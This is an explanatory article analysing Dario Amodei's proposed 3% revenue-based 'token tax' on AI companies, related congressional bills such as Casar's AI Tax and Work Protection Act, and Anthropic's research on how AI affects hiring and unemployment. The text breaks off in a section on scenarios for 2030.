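# Dario Amodei's "token tax" and Anthropic's policies on sharing AI's economic gains

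## What did Amodei propose in May 2025?

A token tax is a tax on the money an AI company earns when people use its models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the idea in *Behind the Curtain*, an interview published by the news site Axios on 28 May 2025. He suggested a rate of about 3%, with the government redistributing the proceeds. In the same interview, he said AI could soon eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

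Amodei led research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before starting Anthropic in 2021. He runs it with his sister Daniela (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of models that write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks on their own. The company became known partly for warning that AI could cause mass harm, for example through biological weapons or a loss of human control. In November 2026 it became the first major AI lab to list on the stock market, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the sale raised more money than any previous IPO.

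Models like Claude handle text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and customers typically pay by the token, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI*. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, a law firm whose AI system reads and writes 50 million tokens in a month would owe $500, and a 3% tax on that sale would be $15. Token sales bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and subscriptions a smaller part, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), which draws on the company's securities filing. OpenAI also sells advertising.

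### The warning

Amodei told Axios that the loss of entry-level jobs could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. With a US labour force of about 170 million and unemployment at 4.2% in May 2025, a rate of 10% would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work, and a rate of 20% about 27 million more. The interview contains no calculation behind the figures. A day later he said on CNN that he had no exact timeline, according to Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*.

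At the time, people mostly used AI models for augmentation, working on a task together with the AI. Amodei expected companies to move towards automation, handing over the whole task, perhaps within a couple of years. According to Axios, he and others feared that employers would then notice the savings, stop opening new positions, leave vacancies unfilled and then replace existing staff. This could happen even in a strong economy. In one scenario that Amodei thought quite possible, there is a cure for cancer, the government no longer runs a deficit and annual growth reaches 10%, yet one person in five is out of work.

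Amodei said he was speaking publicly because the producers of AI owe people honesty about it, and most workers and politicians had no idea what was coming. He hoped to jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing. He knew that critics would accuse him of advertising. Predicting that AI will replace office workers also helps sell it to their employers, and he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest models. He replied by asking sceptics what would follow if he was right. That is a fair argument for preparing, but it doesn't support the 10–20% figure. Axios contrasted his warning with the more cheerful view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written that a lamplighter of the past would find today's prosperity unimaginable.

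Amodei worried about democracy as well as lost income. He argued that democracy rests on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". If a large part of the population can no longer contribute much, they lose that leverage, wealth concentrates, and inequality becomes "scary". He did not explain how this leverage works, but presumably employers and governments have to take some account of people whose work and taxes they need, because those people can strike, quit or move away.

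The remedy he went on to suggest doesn't fully address this argument. A tax and a transfer can replace a lost wage but not the leverage, because someone who lives on a government payment has no work to withhold and keeps the payment only as long as voters and politicians support it.

### The 3%

Amodei described the token tax in only a few lines of the interview. He had already said that the response would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies", and the token tax was a more concrete version of this idea. Whenever someone uses a model and the company earns money from it, "perhaps 3%" of that revenue would be taxed. In describing how the tax would work, Axios quotes Amodei directly only on where the money would go: it "goes to the government and is redistributed in some way". The rate and the reference to revenue are Axios' paraphrase, so they may not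 be his exact words. He added that the tax was clearly not in his economic interest but would be "a reasonable solution to the problem".

Despite its name, this version of the token tax is charged on revenue, not on the number of tokens. If a company halves its prices and its customers use the models as much as before, the tax halves too. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's filing that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. A 3% tax would have raised $18 million less as a result. Price cuts would not have reduced a charge on each token. Congressman Greg Casar has since proposed a charge that counts both tokens and computing power, because he worries that companies would otherwise manipulate their token counts.

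A company also owes a revenue tax whether or not it makes a profit. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have owed about $510 million. By Nolan's account, it had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which the tax would have nearly doubled. A quarter earlier, it had an operating profit of $974 million and would have owed about $350 million.

Amodei left nearly everything else open, including which companies would pay. Many software firms buy access to Claude and sell products built on it, and he did not say in the interview whether they would owe 3% on their own sales or whether only Anthropic would pay. A business that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines pays no AI company for the use, so there may be nothing to tax. How the tax would apply to advertising is also unclear, since a company can earn money from an answer that the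 user gets for free.

Amodei was trying out an idea on two journalists, so it isn't surprising that he left other details open too. He didn't say what would trigger the tax. Axios lists ways of spreading AI wealth among ideas for what to do if his worst fears come true, which suggests a tax that starts after heavy job losses, but he gave no start date or unemployment level himself. The money could go to displaced workers, everyone, or retraining schemes. "The government" presumably means the US government, although AI companies sell all over the world. If a German firm buys tokens from Anthropic, Germany, the US, or both might want the 3%.

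He returned to the idea later without adding detail. On CNN the next day he again supported taxing AI companies, calling it "something we should consider". At a Washington summit in September 2025, described in Axios' *Washington's next big debate*, he said that mass job loss was uncertain but likely enough to justify a warning, and that the government would probably have to "step in, especially during a period of transition, and provide for people". He was, if anything, vaguer about the means than in May, saying "maybe you might want to tax the AI companies", and this time he gave no rate. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, objected at the same event that people and private firms adapt better than such plans assume.

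### How much would 3% raise?

Right after quoting Amodei, Axios adds its own estimate that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as he expects. The Decoder's summary of the interview attributed that estimate to Amodei. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate known for championing universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work), later endorsed the tax but gave a much lower figure, writing in *Tax the Bots* that it could raise billions.

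The arithmetic is short, if one assumes that the tax leaves sales unchanged:

yield = rate × revenue

A 3% tax on $100 billion of revenue would raise $3 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading companies, had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the third quarter Anthropic reported $16.95 billion, and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Together that is about $108 billion a year. The total is rough, because the two companies have historically calculated revenue in different ways and OpenAI's figure comes from an unnamed source.

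| Taxed revenue per year | What it corresponds to | Yield at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $19 billion | Anthropic and OpenAI at their pace of summer 2025 | $0.6 billion |
| $108 billion | The same two companies at their pace of summer 2026 | $3.2 billion |
| $6.7 trillion | Revenue needed to pay 10 million people $20,000 each | $200 billion |
| $33 trillion | Revenue needed for a yield of $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

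So Yang's figure of "billions" is right for today. The tax would currently raise enough to pay about 160,000 people $20,000 a year. Tripling Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue to account for the rest of the industry would still leave the yield below $10 billion.

To raise $1 trillion a year, the tax would need AI companies with sales about as large as the entire output of the United States. US GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025 and should now be between $32 trillion and $33 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars. The comparison is loose because revenue includes what firms buy from one another and GDP does not, and because AI companies also sell abroad. Still, the Axios line is hard to read as an annual figure. It makes more sense as a total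 over ten years, the period over which Washington usually adds up a tax's effects, in which case $2 trillion would mean $200 billion a year.

That $200 billion would pay a modest $20,000 a year to 10 million displaced workers, roughly the low end of Amodei's unemployment forecast. Raising it through the token tax would require about $6.7 trillion of taxed revenue, which is a fifth of current US GDP and some sixty times the current combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. At the high end of the forecast, with 27 million people, the programme would cost $540 billion and require $18 trillion of taxed revenue. No tax rate on the two companies could cover either cost today, since even a 100% tax on their revenue would raise only $108 billion.

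Few people expect OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing as fast as they did between the second and third quarters of 2026, when each grew by nearly half. At that pace, their combined revenue would pass $6.7 trillion in a little under three years. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it does not expect to keep growing at comparable rates, MarketWatch reports. Investors are also hoping for less. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, on which a 3% tax would raise between $10 billion and $14 billion.

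A 3% tax can support displaced workers only if the AI industry is large enough and most of its revenue comes from new output, not from doing existing office work more cheaply. However many people lose their jobs, funding each $20,000 payment requires about $667,000 of AI revenue, around ten times what a typical full-time American worker earns. If an employer replaced someone earning $60,000 a year and paid the whole salary to an AI company, which is more than it would normally agree to, the tax would raise $1,800. Amodei's scenario of 10% annual growth describes an economy with enough new output, but if AI takes the jobs without that growth, the tax would replace very little of the lost pay.

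## Would a token tax work?

Amodei's token tax would be a percentage of sales, so it would behave very differently from a fee on each token, which other people also call a token tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey for Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, lists an AI revenue tax and a token tax separately. It also covers taxes on data centres' electricity, computer chips and layoffs, and higher general taxes on profits and capital gains. The useful comparisons for judging Amodei's idea are a fee per token, a compute tax (a tax on the computing power behind AI) and an ordinary tax on profits.

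Suppose an AI company sells 10 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, which brings in $100 million. It spends $110 million in total, including $60 million on computing power, so it loses money. Then better software lets the same chips produce ten times as many tokens. The company cuts its price by 90%, and customers use ten times as many tokens.

| Tax | What the company pays tax on | Tax before the price cut | Tax after the price cut |
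|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue tax of 3% | Sales | $3 million | $3 million |
| Fee of 30 cents per million tokens | Number of tokens | $3 million | $30 million |
| Compute tax of 5% | Spending on computing power | $3 million | $3 million |
| Profit tax of 21% | Sales minus costs | Nothing | Nothing |

The 21% is the US federal rate on corporate profits. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. One profitable quarter at Anthropic doesn't change this much, since companies owe the tax on a whole year's profit and can deduct earlier losses. A revenue tax would bring in money now, while AI companies are spending more than they earn in order to grow. It is also cruder, because a 3% tax on sales takes 6% of profit from a company with a 50% margin but 30% from a company with a 10% margin.

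Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed a true per-token fee. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, he wanted to charge "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" but did not say what fraction. At $10 per million tokens, each token costs a thousandth of a cent, so a fee of even a hundredth of a cent would make it eleven times as expensive. Falling prices make the right fee even harder to set. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, token prices have recently fallen roughly 200-fold a year. At that pace, a fee worth 3% of today's price would be six times the price a year from now. Customers' bills fall much more slowly because many customers move to newer, more expensive models, but lawmakers would still have to keep revising a per-token fee, while a percentage tax would adjust automatically.

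### Who would bear it?

A law can decide who sends the money to the government, but prices, wages and profits then adjust, and someone else may end up paying. Say Anthropic charges a law firm $100 and owes $3 of it in tax. If it raises the price to $103.09, it still keeps $100 and the law firm bears the whole tax. If it leaves the price alone, it keeps $97, and its owners, staff or suppliers bear the loss. In a competitive market, the textbook formula for a small tax is:

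share passed on to customers = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase what they offer when the price rises by 1%. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut back in response to the same rise. If supply elasticity is 2 and demand elasticity is 1, customers bear two-thirds of the tax, or about $2 of the $3.

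Both numbers are uncertain for AI, and they change over time. Over a few months, AI companies can do little with their data centres except run them, so they would bear more of the tax. Over several years, investors can put their money elsewhere, so customers would bear more. In either case, prices would rise less if customers could switch to an untaxed model.

A token tax could also hurt workers. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that when investors can easily move their money elsewhere, a tax on capital such as computing power lowers wages. The argument is convincing where AI makes workers more productive, because less investment then leaves them with worse tools. Albrecht thinks that easy substitution between AI and labour strengthens the case against the tax. It could also weaken that case, because if an employer can use either a person or a model for a job, raising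 the model's price gives the employer more reason to keep the person.

### Taxing a business input

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which use its models to produce other goods and services. A company might be able to do a job with AI for $98 or with its existing method for $100. A 3% tax would raise the cost of using AI to $100.94, so the company would keep its existing method. The job would then use $2 more in resources than necessary, and the government would collect nothing.

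A token tax could also tax the same AI twice. A software firm might buy $100 of tokens, build a service that checks contracts, and sell it to a law firm for $200. If both sellers owe 3%, the government collects $3 and then $6, for a total of $9, or 4.5% of the final price. A company that ran its own model and sold the same service would owe only $6, so the tax favors large firms that do everything themselves. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) describes the result as "a hidden, arbitrary tax on final outputs". Countries with a value-added tax (VAT) avoid this by letting each business subtract the tax its suppliers charged it. The software firm would then owe $3 instead of $6.

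The tax system already treats workers and machines differently, though, because employers owe payroll tax on wages but not on tokens. OnLabor reports that Bill Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater want to tax tokens and robots for this reason. In the example above, suppose the existing method is a worker who costs $100, of which $7 is payroll tax. The tax moves money to the government without using up resources, so her work costs society at most $93. If she would otherwise be unemployed, replacing her with $98 of AI is wasteful, and a 3% token tax prevents it. If she would soon find equally productive work, replacing her is efficient, and the token tax discourages it. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, suggested that fixing the imbalance could work better than a new tax on computing, according to PYMNTS. Cutting payroll taxes would be one way to do that.

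### Avoidance

AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, as Casar points out, which would make a per-token fee easier to collect. But each developer decides how its own models split text into tokens, so it could lower its tax by making the tokens longer, or by charging for each finished task instead of selling tokens. A revenue tax would prevent this, but companies could avoid it in other ways. When a company sells an office suite with an AI assistant inside, somebody has to decide how much of the price is for AI, and a company that supplies AI to its own subsidiary can set almost any price.

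Open-weight models are harder to tax because anyone can download and run them without paying an AI company. A compute tax would cover the machines that run them, but it would also fall on scientific computing and every other use of the same chips.

A tax on American AI companies alone would also help their foreign rivals. The AI Daily Brief warns that American businesses would route their work through suppliers abroad. Governments can mostly prevent this by exempting exports and taxing sales based on where the customer is, as many countries do with foreign streaming services. Under that rule, Germany rather than the United States could tax a German firm's purchase from Anthropic. Small foreign sellers could still avoid the tax.

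### Tokens first, compute later

The most detailed economic case for taxing tokens, Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), supports a much narrower tax than Amodei's. It addresses what governments should tax if machines become able to do nearly all valuable work, and its answer has two stages.

In the first stage, people earn less and less from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. This is a problem for the United States because about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. Their model describes output as

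Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers get the remaining 1 − α, so a tax on wages can never raise more than that share of output. If labour's share fell from 60% to 10%, a 30% tax on wages would raise 3% of output instead of 18%.

Revenue from a consumption tax would hold up better, because the owners of capital spend money too. In the model, a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t/(1+t) on wages and existing wealth. A 25% tax on purchases works like a 20% tax on both. It doesn't discourage saving, because it raises the price of spending now and later by the same proportion.

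Korinek and Lockwood support a token tax at this stage as one kind of consumption tax. Someone who pays for a chatbot at home would owe it, but a factory or laboratory that uses AI would not. They base the exemption on the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's 1971 result that governments should generally avoid raising revenue in ways that distort how firms produce things. They oppose compute taxes at this stage for the same reason, comparing them to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

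The second stage is more speculative. AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn in data centres and power plants, so little of the output reaches people as wages or consumption. The government has to tax the capital itself, and the authors compare it to someone harvesting a growing tree, who gets less later by cutting more now. In the simplest version, the government takes a share τ of the AI systems' capital each year and people live on the proceeds. They value consumption next year at β times consumption this year. Leaving out the terms that τ does not affect, the government maximises

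Σ β^t × [ln τ + t × ln(1 − τ)]

where t is now the number of years from the start. The first term in the brackets is the benefit of a larger harvest, and the second is the cost of slower growth. The best rate turns out to be τ = 1 − β. If people discount the future by about 4% a year, the government should take about 4% of the AI systems' capital each year. With a higher return on capital and people less willing to postpone consumption, the authors get about 11%. Compute would be a large part of that capital, which is why they move compute taxes to this stage.

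Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though he and Lockwood state that the company had no input into their analysis. Anthropic summarised their proposal in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) and said that such taxes deserve serious study.

Their business exemption would remove most of what Amodei wants to tax. If consumers accounted for a fifth of the roughly $108 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI take in, a 3% tax on that fifth would raise about $650 million a year. The first-stage argument supports taxing consumption in general, with AI subscriptions as one item among many, perhaps at a higher rate because governments can monitor them easily.

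Korinek and Lockwood do allow one argument for taxing AI at work. When redistribution is costly, the tax can steer developers towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them. They add that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value. So the best economic argument for Amodei's broader tax applies before the mass unemployment he was worried about.

### Why single out AI?

Many tax specialists would prefer no AI tax. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing between taxes before deciding what they want a tax to do. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that they expect a specific AI tax to slow adoption without necessarily raising enough to help much with the national debt. Discouraging AI use and raising revenue also conflict, because reduced use leaves less to tax. Gordon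 and Patel would instead change how the government taxes capital in general.

A Tax Foundation commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a tax on tokens would be a step backwards. The early United States relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods, mostly because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries. Later technology made it possible to tax income and consumption broadly. This history is a good reason not to build a whole tax system on tokens. But ease of collection still matters, and a token tax would be easier to collect because a handful of companies make a large share of AI sales.

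Existing taxes would also bring in more money if AI makes the economy grow. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, as TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reports. They warn that the gain may be smaller if the growth goes to capital rather than wages. The left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants to tax capital gains as they build up, Leddy reports. Unlike a token tax, this would directly tax the gains of people who have become rich from AI companies' rising share prices, even if the companies make no profit.

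Casar disagrees with the economists who prefer taxing profits. He told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a direct tax raises more money as companies use more AI. This is a fair point about matching revenue to need, but it doesn't address the waste from taxing a business input.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

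Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, would create such a tax. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), AI companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. These rates would rise by formula when unemployment exceeds 5%. The bill uses the U-4 unemployment rate, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA. In addition to the usual count, U-4 includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none.

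The bill differs from the charge on tokens and computing power that Casar described in his op-ed. Even its token half is based on the tokens' market value instead of their number, so it avoids the tenfold jump in the example above. Casar told the Times that the higher-of-two rule is meant to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. The token half results in a higher tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue, which could happen at a company with many free users. If it earned $100 million from AI but processed tokens worth $200 million, it would owe $4 million instead of $3 million. Free use would count only if the tax covers all tokens a company processes, as in PRIA's summary, but Casar's office describes the tax as covering the tokens that companies sell.

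The tax covers companies that develop, modify or sell access to large models, with exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses. It also counts certain deals between related companies, which makes it harder to hide revenue in a subsidiary. Unlike Korinek and Lockwood, Casar does not exempt business use. That exemption would be hard to justify in his tax because businesses are where AI would replace workers.

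For open-weight models, the company that deploys the model pays the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. This closes part of the gap, but the tax authorities would have to decide whether a company had used a model for that purpose. That is easy to decide when a bank lays off 500 clerks after installing a model, but difficult when a bank doubles its business without hiring anyone.

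All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, named after the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to create jobs in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would be full-time, at 30 hours a week or more, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to training. A 3% rate would raise roughly $3 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI today, enough to pay for about 50,000 jobs at an assumed cost of $60,000 each.

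Casar introduced the bill on 6 August 2026 with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and it went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Ro Khanna joined them two weeks later. The House has not held a recorded vote on the bill. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

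Other members of Congress have proposed taxing different things. Senator Brian Schatz's plan, the closest to Amodei's, would put an excise tax on AI companies' revenue and give federal help to states and cities that hire displaced workers (Kumaresan, 2026, *AI Tax Coming?*). Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on the energy that data centres consume, and Ron Wyden would tax data-centre operators' gross receipts. Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund. His plan would give the public a stake in AI companies' future growth, while the others would mostly provide yearly income.

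### Tying the tax to unemployment

If the White House adviser Jacob Helberg is right about how well people and private firms adapt, new businesses will hire the people who lose their jobs to AI. The tax would then be unnecessary, and it could slow those businesses down, since many of them would use AI. Supporters can reply that a tax tied to unemployment would stay low unless Helberg is wrong.

Casar's bill follows this approach only in part, because it charges 2% or 3% even when nearly everyone has work. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says in his office's announcement that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses. But it would raise plenty if AI sales boomed and jobs held up, so the rate would have to start at zero to answer Helberg fully.

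Unemployment is also an awkward trigger for the tax. It rises in ordinary recessions, when AI may have nothing to do with it, and it misses people who retire early or go back to college after losing a job. People in Work Protection jobs also count as employed, so a successful jobs programme would lower the unemployment rate, and with it the tax rate that funds the programme. Lawmakers could fix this by leaving those jobs out of the calculation.

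### Which objections are fatal?

Careful design can address most of the practical objections. Taxing a percentage of sales avoids the need to count tokens or adjust the rate as prices fall, a VAT-style credit prevents double taxation on resale, and taxing by the customer's location covers most foreign suppliers. Open-weight models mainly limit how high the rate can go, since few companies would run their own models to avoid a 3% tax, but many might to avoid a 20% tax.

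The objection about scale is more serious, and better drafting can't solve it. Supporting millions of unemployed people would take a rate far above 3%, which would drive customers towards untaxed models and worsen the distortion. The business exemption that Korinek and Lockwood recommend would remove much of the distortion, but it would leave less to tax. If AI displaces workers on the scale Amodei described, most of the money will have to come from broader taxes on consumption, profits and capital gains. A token tax could still fund a modest jobs or retraining programme while the leading AI companies owe little or no tax on their profits.

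## What does Anthropic's own research show about jobs?

How much a token tax would need to raise depends on how many people AI puts out of work. Anthropic's economists study this and have so far found signs of slower hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no clear rise in unemployment. Much of their work draws on the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for.

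### How the Index works

Suppose an office manager pastes a German supplier's contract into Claude and asks for an English translation. If the conversation falls into the Index's sample, an AI system reads and labels it, and the researchers see only totals for large groups of conversations. The system labels the conversation as work rather than coursework or personal use. It also matches the request to the closest task in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. Here the closest task is translating documents, which is listed under interpreters and translators. Because the manager handed over the whole task with one instruction, the conversation counts as automation. If she had asked Claude to check her own translation or explain a clause, it would have counted as augmentation.

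The Index counts the conversation as use of AI for translators' work, although no translator took part. It can't show whether the firm would otherwise have paid a translator, relied on the manager's school German or left the contract unread. A translator loses work only in the first case. Such mismatches between users' jobs and their tasks are common. In Anthropic's (2026) newest report, published in June, managers make up 23% of the Claude users who answered a survey, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions.

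Claude's users also differ from the workforce as a whole. About 30% of the survey's respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. The Index doesn't cover people who use only other companies' models.

### Has automation grown?

Amodei co-authored the first report, published in February 2025, three months before his warning. In it, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) classified 43% of use as automation and 57% as augmentation. Software development accounted for 37% of use.

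Automation's share of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, has risen only a little, although Amodei expected companies to move towards automation. It reached about 50% in Anthropic's September 2025 report and then slipped back. PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, so automation made up at most 47% in February. Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software automate much more, with a share of 77% in the September report. That share had fallen sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified.

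These percentages count conversations, so a one-line translation is given the same weight as a programming job that takes hours. Employers could hand over far more work without changing the share much. The June report has some evidence that how people delegate depends on the product. When people write a blog post with Claude in its chat and office products, the median conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, where Claude works through long tasks on its own, the median blog-post session contains a single human prompt.

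### Exposed jobs and unemployment

To find out whether any of this costs people their jobs, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, compared workers whose tasks people already do with Claude to workers whose tasks they don't. Their March 2026 study first gives each occupation a score called observed exposure. In simplified form:

observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × weight)

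A task's weight is 1 if people mostly automate it with Claude and 0.5 if they mostly use Claude as an assistant. The weight is 0 if a language model couldn't speed the task up, or if the Index shows too little work-related use of Claude for it. For example, a paralegal might spend half her time on drafting that Claude automates, a fifth on research that Claude assists with, and the rest in meetings. Her exposure would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6, or 60%.

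Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. Computing and mathematical occupations as a group score 33%, although language models could in theory speed up 94% of their tasks. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. A high score doesn't mean Claude does the work reliably. Anthropic's January 2026 Index report found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

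Massenkoff and McCrory then took the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no exposure, and followed both groups in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They measured how the gap between the groups changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022:

effect = change in unemployment among exposed workers − change among unexposed workers

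Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as higher interest rates. The result was a slight increase, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the paper's estimate, the method would detect an effect of about one percentage point, so a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group, from 3% to 6%, would have shown up clearly. But the exposed group is a quarter of the labour force, so one point is about 400,000 people, and a smaller effect could go unnoticed. The method would also miss job losses that AI caused equally in both groups.

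The survey is public, so outsiders can check the unemployment figures, but the exposure scores depend on Anthropic's own data. The Yale Budget Lab instead tracked the mix of occupations across the economy and also found nothing unusual as of October 2025.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Unemployment is a poor measure for people who have just left college. Many have no previous occupation for the survey to record, and some stop looking for work and so don't count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. About 2% of them started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and this rate held steady. The rate for highly exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point from 2024. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022.

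That result is only just statistically significant, and the paper reports no such fall among workers over 25. The younger people may have stayed in their old jobs, found work elsewhere or gone back to college. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of this result days after publication because the labels of the two groups were swapped.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study from August 2025, makes the finding more credible. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed jobs, according to Fortune (2025). Like Massenkoff and McCrory, they attribute the decline mainly to slower hiring rather than to workers losing their jobs. The 13% figure isn't directly comparable with Massenkoff and McCrory's, which measures the rate at which people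 start jobs rather than the number employed. But the two studies used different data and found declines in the same age group and occupations. Neither study proves that AI is the cause, since employers who hired too many programmers during the pandemic would also have cut back on beginners first.

McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, summed up 18 months of the company's research in a July 2026 essay, which Lichtenberg describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026). He concluded that AI had not yet significantly affected the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Newer data still showed no deterioration among workers exposed to AI relative to others, though hiring of young people had softened. He added that, at least as far as AI is concerned, "I don't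 expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now".

Part of his explanation is that no occupation in O*NET consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Claude did half the work of a ten-person team, five people could do the rest, and the employer would need the other five only if it had more work for them.

### Inside companies

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend at the company itself, where junior positions make up a shrinking share of technical hiring. The share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary of the study. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. But Anthropic also tripled in size over the past year, so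 a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires. For example, 9% of 300 hires is the same number of people as 27% of 100.

In November, Anthropic published interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they once would have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

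Anthropic's customers seem to have reached the first two stages of the sequence Amodei described in 2025, since they are opening fewer positions and leaving vacancies unfilled. There is little sign of the third stage, in which employers replace existing staff. These companies chose to buy Claude, so they probably use AI more than most. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, provides some independent support. Human resources executives told researchers that they, too, see AI's effects more in avoided hiring than in layoffs. According to the brief, employment grew by 10% over two years at firms that adopted business AI tools, though growing firms may just be more likely to buy them.

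Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. Evidence that Claude replaces new hires helps sell it, while evidence of mass layoffs could bring regulation. Outside researchers questioned the motives behind the staff study, according to *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting. The Guardian noted at the time that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. The company studies are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

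### Three scenarios for 2030

For the years ahead, Anthropic has a model of the US economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from the observed-exposure scores and a Census Bureau survey of firms. Together these imply that workers and firms now use AI for about 1.4% of all the work tasks in the economy. The authors then choose how far that share rises by 2030, how much faster AI makes each task, and how often it replaces the worker instead of assisting. For overall productivity, the model comes close to a short formula:

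productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks done with AI × gain per task

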